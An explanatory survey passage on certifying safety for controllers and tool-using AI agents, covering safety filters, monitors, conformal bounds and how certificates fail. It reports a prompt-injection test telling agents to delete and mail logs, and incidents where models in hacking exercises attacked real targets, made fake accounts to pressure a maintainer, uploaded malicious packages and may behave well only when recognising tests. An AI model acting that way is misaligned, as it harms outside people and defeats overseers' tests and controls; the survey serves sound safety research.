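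The mentor's behaviour must therefore follow a simpler pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They measure this with the Littlestone dimension, or with the VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. Both limit how arbitrarily the correct actions can vary. The algorithm then works as follows:

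1. Give a weight to each policy the mentor might be following, and use the weights to propose an action.
2. Look for an earlier situation where the agent asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the same action. If none lies within a set distance, ask and follow the advice.
3. Otherwise take the proposed action. At random moments, ask anyway and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

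The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor has chosen the same action somewhere nearby. Together, they make the total added risk go to zero as T grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek rewards and whose actions determine which states they reach later. It defines loss as the gap between the agent's rewards and those the mentor would have earned from the same start. The loss of an agent that enters a trap therefore keeps growing, whereas under asymptotic optimality the agent counts as successful once it does its best inside the trap. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero, without any resets.

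They may go to zero very slowly. If the state has n components, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). These figures leave out constant factors:

| State components | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 6 | 37% | 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and an agent may need less help in practice. Plaut and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the number of questions needed to cover the state space, and expect that earlier recordings could reduce that number considerably. They do not yet consider the algorithm practical.

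The mentor has to be available at every step and answer before the agent acts, but doesn't have to be optimal or explain anything. The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If a human supervisor would cause an accident in 5% of runs, an agent that matches the supervisor will too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

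### Recognising when to ask

The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure exactly how similar two situations are, in a representation where similar situations require similar actions. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a representation based on size alone puts two very different cases close together. Measuring distance perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

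A robot can also learn when to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot on recorded data to predict how well it would do alone and how well it would do with human assistance. These predictions can be wrong in situations unlike the recorded ones, where help matters most.

Language-model agents often fail to notice what they don't know. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or obscured. A simulated colleague supplied a missing fact if the agent asked the right question. Four models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, the most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, asked for 61% of the missing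 facts and GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results, even on the kind of task it had not trained on. The missing facts were gaps in instructions, not physical dangers, but an agent that guesses at missing facts does not meet the condition in Plaut and colleagues' proof.

### Can a simulator supply the dangerous data?

A simulated pendulum can fall a million times without harm, so a simulator can provide the variety of data that a real experiment lacks. To transfer a certificate to the real machine, the engineer has to know how much the machine's behavior can differ from the simulator's.

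Suppose a barrier certificate B has Lipschitz constant K and falls by at least m at every step in the simulator. If the real next state is always within g of the simulated one, B is at most Kg higher at the real state than at the simulated one. So the certificate remains valid on the real machine if Kg is at most m. The limit g has to hold at every state and input the proof covers, including the dangerous ones the engineer wanted to avoid visiting.

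Measurements at safe states bound the gap elsewhere only if the engineer also assumes a limit on how quickly the gap changes between states. If the measured gap is 0.02 and its slope is at most 0.5, the gap at a state 0.3 away could be as large as 0.17. This approach can still require far fewer samples than learning the dynamics from scratch. If the gap's slope limit is ten times smaller than that of the dynamics, the grid of real measurements can be ten times coarser in each direction. For six state components, the 64 million samples in the earlier example would fall to 64. This reduction depends on the slope limit being correct, and a worn joint that sticks at certain angles could violate that limit.

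Engineers can also vary the simulator's masses, friction and delays at random and count how often the controller fails. The sampling bounds from the previous section then cover the real machine only if it is like a random draw from the simulated ones. This condition fails if every version of the simulator lacks some real effect, such as a loose cable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell similarly object to training agents entirely in a controlled laboratory, arguing that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations the laboratory did not contain.

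An engineer can still use simulation to make real experiments safer, by finding a candidate fallback controller and a small starting set from which to explore. The safety of the first step on the real machine then depends on an assumed limit on how much the machine differs from the simulation, and the engineer has no measurements from the machine to check that assumption.

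## Can activity logs certify an AI agent that uses software tools?

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software. The model is given a goal, chooses a tool call such as reading a file or sending an email, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. In control terms, the model is the controller, and the files, accounts and services it acts on are the environment. Agents usually log every call and its result, so trajectory data are plentiful.

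These agents differ from a pendulum controller in two ways that matter for a proof. Some of their actions, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, are irreversible. Developers also replace the model every few months, so a proof about one model soon becomes obsolete. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) therefore certifies a safety filter instead of a model. The filter sits between the model and the environment and blocks some calls. The certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that any model behind the filter causes irreversible harm during a task of bounded length.

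### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A model can base its next call on the whole transcript, which keeps growing and hardly ever repeats. An engineer can't estimate probabilities by counting situations that occur only once. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of true-or-false facts that the engineer chooses. In their file-system sandbox there are four:

- The agent is in the protected production directory.
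- It has permission to write.
- It has received confirmation for the change.
- It has already issued a destructive call.

Each combination of answers is one state, so the sandbox needs only a small number of states. There are also only six actions: read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and HALT (which stops the agent and hands control to a human).

The environment then reduces to a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the sandbox, for example, a read obtains confirmation half the time. The filter D lists the actions it permits in each state, always including HALT.

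If the engineer knew P, dynamic programming would give the worst possible risk. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more calls, starting from state s. It is 1 in harmful states and 0 after HALT. In all other states V_0 is 0, and

V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′).

At every state, the formula uses the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm. No model can have a higher chance of causing harm than this, even if it uses the whole transcript or chooses at random.

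### Estimating the probabilities from logs

Each row of the table gives the outcome probabilities for one state and action, which the engineer estimates from the recorded outcomes. But the logging agent decided what to try next after seeing earlier outcomes. For example, it might stop using a tool after the tool first fails. The number of observations then depends on the results, so standard formulas for a fixed sample size don't apply.

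Baheri and Wei solve this by fixing a number n₀ for each row before anyone looks at the logs. They use exactly the first n₀ outcomes and discard the rest. The true probabilities then lie within a distance β of the observed frequencies, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences and

β = √( (2/n₀) ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) ).

Here k is the number of outcomes the engineer considers possible for that row, and R is the number of rows with more than one possible outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all rows at once. If a row has fewer than n₀ observations, the method ignores those observations and allows every distribution over the possible outcomes.

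Let C(s, a) be the set of distributions that remain possible for a row. The certified bound V̄ comes from the same recursion as before, with a second worst case:

V̄_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) V̄_{k−1}(s′).

The inner maximum is easy to compute. It moves up to β/2 of probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous one.

For example, suppose an agent has one working state and three tools: write, delete and HALT. A write usually leaves the agent in the working state but sometimes corrupts a shared file, which counts as harm. A delete has the same two outcomes, but the logs contain no deletes. So k = 2 and R = 2. Suppose also that δ = 0.05, 1% of the recorded writes caused harm, and the filter forbids deletes.

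| Recorded writes used | Radius β | Worst harm probability per write | Bound for ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 5.7% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 1.5% | 14% |

Treating the 1% as exact would give 9.6%. If the filter permitted deletes, the bound would be 100%, because the logs can't rule out that a delete always causes harm.

Much of the excess in the first line comes from the inequality used to derive β, which doesn't adjust for how rare the harm is. At the same confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability of harm would be 1.8% per write, which would lower the ten-call bound from 44% to 17%.

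### One certificate for every model

Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every controller that respects the filter has a probability of at most V̄_T(s₀) of causing harm within T calls from the starting state s₀. The calculation doesn't use the model, so a developer can replace the model and keep the certificate.

The filter blocks dangerous actions that the logs don't cover, so a new model can't take them. Without such a filter, logs made under one fixed linear controller could certify only that controller. Safety filters of this kind (also called shields) always cover every controller behind them, so Baheri and Wei don't claim this part is new. Their contribution is to build one from logs that somebody else's agent happened to produce, without a simulator or an assumed prior distribution.

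The engineer also has to decide what to forbid. A filter that permits only HALT has zero risk but makes the agent useless. Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything, then forbid one action in one state at a time, each time choosing the removal that lowers the risk bound most relative to the useful activity lost. They stop once the bound is within the risk budget. The engineer can use the same logs to design and certify the filter, because the confidence statement is about the table of probabilities and holds for every filter simultaneously.

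### Checking the certificate where the truth is known

The first test uses a 7 × 7 grid whose central 3 × 3 block is harmful. The agent starts in one corner, must reach the opposite corner, and slips on 16% of its moves. Baheri and Wei know the true probabilities, so they can compute the true worst-case risk. Without a filter, that risk is about 100% over 16 moves.

A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 10% had a certified risk of 7.2%. Its actual worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that always played the most dangerous permitted move caused harm in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes.

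The certificate is a statement about randomly drawn logs, so they repeated the procedure on 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes.

| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average real worst-case risk | Datasets where the real risk stayed within the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 100 of 100 |

The theorem guarantees this for at least 95% of datasets, so the bound is conservative. The actual risk rises with more data because narrower confidence sets let the filter forbid less. Discarding surplus observations also makes the filter more restrictive. The filter built from 12,000 episodes forbids 50.5% of the state–action pairs, but it would forbid only 25.5% if the method could use every observation.

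### A danger that never appears in the logs

In the file-system sandbox, the task is to change a file in production after obtaining confirmation. The agent can cause harm in two ways. It can give itself access to production before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send a message. The logs come from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never does either.

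Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and tested each with an adversary behind it. The risks are averages over 200 repetitions, rounded to two decimals.

| How the filter was built | Certified risk | Adversary's real risk | Share of state–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimated probabilities as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certify only the logging agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
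| Forbid everything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets (Baheri and Wei) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The first method assigns unseen dangers zero probability, so it certified zero risk, forbade nothing, and failed against the adversary every time. The second certificate may be true of the scripted agent, but it gives no assurance about any other agent. A competent agent still completed 99% of its tasks behind all five filters.

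Seven controllers were then tested with the same filter: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each language model run both with and without random sampling. None of the activity logs came from the language models. In 39 of the 150 episodes for each controller, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The model could try again after the filter blocked a call, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode.

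| Controller | Unsafe episodes, no filter | Unsafe episodes, filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no sampling | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no sampling | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no sampling | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sampling | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

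None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 filtered episodes. From this result alone, the zero-failure bound puts each controller's failure rate at no more than 2% with 95% confidence.

The 7B model without sampling was unsafe only when attacked. Without the filter, it carried out the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. With the filter, it tried to in all 39, and the filter blocked the delete each time. The 3B model completed more tasks with the filter than without it. It tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the filter blocked that call, it often then asked. The 1.5B model always opened with the same forbidden call and made no further progress.

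These models are small, and the sandbox has only six tools. The theorem would also apply to a far more capable model if that model could act only through the listed tools and the other assumptions held.

### Somebody has to list what can happen

The filter blocked the right calls even though no log showed them causing harm. It could do this because the engineer had listed which states might follow from every state and action, and had marked some of them as harmful.

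In the small example with the write tool, the bound on the probability of harm depends heavily on whether the engineer lists harm as a possible outcome of a write. Suppose none of 1,000 recorded writes caused harm. If the engineer lists harm, the radius of 0.094 still allows a harm probability of 4.7% per write, and the bound for ten calls is 38%. If the engineer leaves harm off the list, the same logs give a bound of zero.

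The confidence sets leave some probability for almost every listed outcome, so the sandbox's certified risk of 0.00 means that the filter had cut off essentially every listed route to harm. The estimated probabilities therefore made little difference there. They matter more on the grid, where any move near the block can slip into it and the filter has to balance small risks against progress.

Listing too many outcomes is safe but makes the filter stricter. On the grid, allowing every state to follow every move roughly doubles the radius. Omitting an outcome that can occur invalidates the guarantee, and the calculation does not reveal the omission. The first harmful outcome in the logs would reveal it, but the logs may never contain one if the agent avoids risky situations.

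Such lists are hard to complete for real software. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent asked to delete temporary outputs. The agent's memory lists a folder as disposable, but someone may since have replaced it with a link to shared results. The paper's system keeps a set of plausible "worlds", one for each safety-relevant interpretation of the evidence, and acts only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise it makes a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder.

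Akewar and Ranjan show that the probability of an unsafe action is at most α + β, where α is the calibrated chance of wrongly discarding the true world and β (unrelated to the radius above) is the chance that the system's list of candidate worlds omits it. With α set to 5% in a simulator, the system acted unsafely in 2.6% of episodes, compared with 41.2% for an agent that acted on the most plausible world alone. However, the list always included the true world in the main experiment, so β was zero. For an agent working with real files, β is the harder term to estimate.

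### Do the facts capture everything relevant in the history?

Baheri and Wei make the Markov assumption that the chosen facts and the current action determine the probabilities of the next state, whatever else the transcript contains. This assumption fails if the facts record that the agent has confirmation but not which file it covers. The same write would then be harmless after one transcript and harmful after another, even though both transcripts give the same state.

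A statistical test of the Markov assumption checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state and action are known. For each state and action with enough data, the test compares the recorded outcomes across different previous states.

| Environment | Rows tested | Rows where history mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 |
| Sandbox | 15 | 0 |
| Sandbox without the confirmation fact | 7 | 4 |

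The test can expose a missing fact but can't show that the facts are complete, because it covers only situations in the logs and looks only one state back. Looking further back requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no row of the grid had enough observations to test. An engineer who adds a fact after a failed test needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the old ones influenced the choice of facts.

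The proof can allow for some dependence on history. Suppose the outcome probabilities for the same state and action differ by at most η between any two transcripts, measured in the same way as β. The engineer then adds η to every radius, which raises the bound by at most Tη/2.

With ten calls, an η of 0.01 could add five percentage points of risk, which is the entire risk budget in the sandbox. The history test is much too coarse to establish that η is this small. In the sandbox, randomly shuffled records often show apparent differences of almost 0.20, and a real dependence of that size could add up to 100 percentage points.

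The dependence doesn't matter if the filter has blocked every listed route to harm, because the risk is then zero whatever the probabilities of the listed outcomes. An engineer who doubts the Markov assumption should therefore prefer a filter whose safety doesn't rely on estimated probabilities, even if it forbids more.

### Does the environment care who is acting?

The certificate carries over to a new model only if the environment responds in the same way to every model. For example, a file system responds to a delete command in the same way whichever model issues it, as long as the listed action or the state records which directory the file is in.

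People and other agents can respond differently depending on which model they are dealing with. Suppose an employee gave the confirmation in the sandbox. A more persuasive model might obtain it more often, including for changes the employee should have refused, and the estimated probability of one half would no longer apply. Websites that treat automated visitors differently cause the same problem. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity.

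The certificate still holds under a prompt injection. The injection changes which actions the model chooses, and the certificate already covers a model that always picks the worst permitted action. An injection would become a problem if the attacker could also change how the tools respond.

### When stopping is dangerous

The filter always permits HALT, and the proof assumes that HALT is safe from every state that is not already harmful. That assumption is reasonable for an agent editing files. It is less reasonable for an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new system, and it is false for a car approaching an obstacle at speed.

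Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build a filter that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one instead of stopping. Their starting point is reachability analysis, which asks from which states a controller can still avoid failure. Let ℓ(s) be the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget, so that a negative margin means failure. The value of a situation is the smallest margin along the way if the controller does its best from now on:

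V = max over controllers of the minimum over time of ℓ(s).

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The filter estimates V for the situation that would follow each proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest estimate.

Both methods look ahead several steps. Baheri and Wei compute how much harm the worst permitted controller could do, whereas Pandya and colleagues compute whether the best possible controller could still prevent failure, because their filter takes over at that moment.

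They obtain the estimate by reinforcement learning. A language model with one billion parameters reads a text description of the situation and learns from many simulated runs which actions end in failure. They tested it in three simulations:

- **Driving.** The trained model steered a vehicle past obstacles and failed in 18.8% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which had no such training, failed in 59.4%. A filter with access to the exact positions failed in 13.2%.
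- **Shopping.** An agent had a limited number of steps to bring a full cart under $50. The trained model succeeded from 7 of 8 starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o, while the untrained version of the same model succeeded from 5.
- **Advice.** The filter could only send messages to a simulated driver. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The filter was told the correct manoeuvre in both cases, so this experiment measures how well it persuades.

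Pandya and colleagues also tried a filter that simply stops the vehicle. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because each simulation ended when the filter intervened. The vehicle reached its goal no more often than it did without a filter.

These failure rates are measured, and no theorem bounds them. The exact value function would identify the situations from which failure is avoidable, but the trained network only approximates it, with no bound on the error. In the driving test, when a proposed action led to a situation from which the filter's own recovery failed, the filter detected this only 56% of the time. In a random environment, even an exact solution of the training equation would not guarantee that failure is avoidable, because the equation averages over possible outcomes, and the average can be positive even when some of them are failures.

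The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open problem for many kinds of agents. An engineer could still certify a failure rate by running one agent with the finished filter on fresh random cases and applying the sampling bounds, but the result would cover only that agent with that filter.

### Certificates for one particular agent

If the developer doesn't plan to change the agent's model, the agent can be treated as part of the system under study. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces runs to true-or-false facts, but it estimates only how often one state follows another. These frequencies mix the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so they apply only to that agent. The monitor uses them to predict the probability that a run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.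 The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no other study in its collection that treats agent safety probabilistically.

In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without a monitor. A strict monitor that halted the agent reduced this to 2.6%, but also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%. With a monitor that warned it and let it reconsider, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.1% of runs and completed 47.7% of tasks.

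Wang, Poskitt and colleagues derive how many runs they would need to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the predicted probabilities are within 10 percentage points of the true ones. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. They used 30 per task, so the results show that the monitor is useful but do not certify its predictions. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would assume that the chosen facts capture the relevant history.

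Treating each complete run as a single sample, as in the conformal methods for robots, avoids that assumption. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, do this for agents that look up documents and call tools:

1. Score how suspicious each step of a run looks, from 0 to 1, and combine the scores into one score for the run.
2. Collect n calibration runs and have a person or a reliable program check which of them really failed.
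3. Accept future runs whose score is below a threshold. Choose the highest threshold for which the number of accepted failures among the calibration runs, plus one, is at most α(n + 1).

If the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, the probability that the next run is both accepted and faulty is at most α. With 99 calibration runs and an α of 8%, the threshold may accept at most seven faulty calibration runs.

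This probability is calculated over all runs, including those the system rejects, so it can be low simply because the system rejects nearly everything. In the most realistic test, Opoku and Banahene made the documents harder to find and increased the share of tasks that needed a tool. A version of their method that adapts to such changes kept accepted failures to 5.5% of all runs, but it intervened in 86.4% of them. About 40% of the runs it accepted were therefore faulty, which matters more than the 5.5% to someone relying on the accepted answers.

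In the same test, a threshold fixed before the change let through failures in 22.9% of runs, almost three times the target of 8%. The changed tasks were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the theorem for the fixed threshold did not apply. The adaptive version has a theorem for changed conditions, but it requires a known limit on how much the risk can differ between similar runs, and Opoku and Banahene estimate this limit from the data.

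*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's own actions also alter the situations it meets later. Adding a filter can have the same effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that logs made without a filter need not reveal the risk once the filter changes the agent's behaviour. In the paper's 389 paired reruns, one filter stopped 34 attacks, but five other attacks succeeded only with the filter in place.

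A developer can avoid this gap by calibrating on runs made with the filter on, or by using a bound, like Baheri and Wei's, that covers every way a model might react to a blocked call.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a trajectory certificate for a learned monitor that stops runs likely to fail, using simple rules such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool returns an error". The paper proves limits on how often the monitor stops a run that needed no intervention and how often it misses one that did. The proof assumes that runs are exchangeable within each of these two groups. On a set of real software bugs, the monitor saved 34% of tokens and wrongly stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The limits cover harm only if the developer counts harmful runs, not just unsuccessful ones, as needing intervention.

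In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studies agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Each stage outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one. The probability that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of the stages' failure probabilities, so if each of the two stages fails at most 5% of the time, the whole run fails at most 10% of the time. In tests on data like the calibration data, both sets contained the right answer in 92.7% of cases on average, above the target of 90%.

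Li then applied the first stage to traffic from a different network dataset. In all 12 tests, none of the sets contained the right answer, although the classifier's best guess was still right in up to 78% of cases. Nearly all the sets were empty, which an operator could have noticed without knowing the right answers.

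## What can invalidate a certificate after deployment?

Any certificate can lapse after deployment, because it covers the environment and the controller only as they were during data collection. The environment may later change, the controller may behave differently, or people may adapt to the controller. Li's traffic classifier, for example, lost its guarantee on the second dataset although nobody had changed the classifier. If someone tampered with the recorded data, the certificate was never valid.

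### The environment changes

Some changes that can invalidate a certificate are gradual, such as motor wear. In the scalar example from the section on noise, the engineer used the data to bound a between 1.1 and 1.3, and certified u = −0.4x. If a is 1.3, this controller multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. If wear then reduces the motor's effect to a fraction b of what the controller commands, the factor becomes 1.3 − 0.4b, which reaches 1 when the motor has lost a quarter of its strength. With any further loss, the state grows.

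An engineer who expects wear can include it in the proof. If b may fall to 0.6, u = −0.4x fails the test, but u = −1.2x passes, because it multiplies the state by a factor between −0.1 and 0.58. The proof then applies only while b stays at or above 0.6.

A software update can suddenly change the environment. For example, if a file system that used to move deleted files to a recycle bin now erases them, thousands of deletions logged before the update no longer show what a deletion does.

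Unfamiliar situations are harder to plan for. Waymo's driverless taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Yet on 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

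The 82% figure is compatible with these incidents. It counts injury crashes, so a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone doesn't affect it. It is also an average, so rare situations barely change it. Suppose human drivers would have had 270 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, had about 49. Suppose also that 27,000 of the miles, or 0.01%, ran past freeway closures. Even if the cars had injury crashes a hundred times as often as humans on those miles, this would add fewer than three crashes and lower the figure from 82% to 81%.

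An average can also hide differences between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

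Waymo's figures also end in June, five months before the incidents. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company's cars and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier. Cars that share software don't fail independently, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too.

### The agent behaves differently

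If a developer replaces an agent's model, a certificate remains valid only if it covers every model behind a fixed filter. Even the same model can behave differently in use than in tests, because anything it reads can affect its choices, including signs that someone is testing it. Two investigations from 2026 are relevant to this problem.

The first concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of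 its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack with simulated tools. During a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not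 to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model's answers to questions about safety are therefore weak evidence of how it will act during a task.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
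| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates don't prove that a model is safe. When GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm, so it might attack more often if the target were easier. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, while the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests more often. The rates could also overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often where it believes that real people are involved.

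A controller that can recognise tests would undermine any sampling guarantee. Suppose it recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, but causes harm in 20% of all other runs. It would fail only 1% of its tests, but it would fail 20% of real runs if it never mistook one for a test. Running more tests of the same kind would make the engineer more confident that the real failure rate is about 1%.

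The second investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly said it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

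When Anthropic replayed the run with stronger evidence that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, however, attacked significantly less often once there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

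The two investigations found that models harmed or tried to harm real targets during hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, where Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely. They also don't directly compare tests with ordinary use, because every real incident happened during a test and the follow-up experiments used replays or simulations. The results therefore neither prove nor rule out that some of these models behave well only when they notice a test.

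The most dependable remedy is a barrier that works regardless of what the model does. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the isolation was an assumption about the environment, and it was false. A filter like Baheri and Wei's would have had the same gap if its engineer had not listed the internet among the things an action could reach.

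### Other people and agents respond

Suppose pedestrians step in front of a delivery robot in 1% of encounters, and the robot fails to stop in one such case in 1,000, so there is one collision in 100,000 encounters. A new controller halves the braking failures, so the predicted rate from the old records is one collision in 200,000. But people learn that the robot reliably gives way, and soon they step in front of it in 10% of encounters. The collision rate becomes one in 20,000, five times the original rate. The prediction was wrong because the records, though accurate, described how people reacted to the old controller.

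Automated systems can interfere with each other even if none of them learns. Suppose two companies install controllers in the environment x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and each certifies its own controller while the other one is switched off. Each controller applies −1.2x, which on its own brings the state to zero in one step. Together they apply −2.4x, so the next state is −1.2x, and the state changes sign and grows by 20% at every step. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warn that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that can't be predicted from the properties of each agent.

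An agent may also try to change how others respond, as with the fake accounts in the UK AISI incident.

An engineer can avoid predicting people's habits by proving safety for every reaction within a limit. If a robot moves slowly enough to stop wherever a person could step out, the proof needs only a limit on how fast people move. The robot has to move more slowly, but the method works because physics restricts what pedestrians can do. Persuasion, trading and hacking have no comparable limit, so the engineer has to collect new data after each change of controller or assume a margin for changes in reactions, like the planner that kept an extra distance from other agents.

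### Someone alters the data

In the scalar example, suppose a is 1.3 and the state moved from 1 to 1.2 under a disturbance of −0.1. An attacker lowers the recorded 1.2 by about 8%, to 1.1. Using the correct noise bound of 0.1, the engineer concludes that a is between 1.0 and 1.2, and may certify u = −0.25x. Under that controller, the real state grows by 5% at each step.

Errors chosen by an attacker do more damage than random errors of the same size. Hampei Sasahara demonstrated this for direct data-driven control in *Adversarial Attacks to Direct Data-driven Control for Destabilization* (2023). The attack calculates how each recorded number affects the eigenvalues of the controlled system, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that makes the system less stable. These small changes could destabilise a system that would have had a large stability margin with clean data.

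If 100 recorded numbers affect an eigenvalue equally, random errors in them mostly cancel and typically shift it about ten times as far as a single error would. Errors that all have the harmful sign shift it a hundred times as far.

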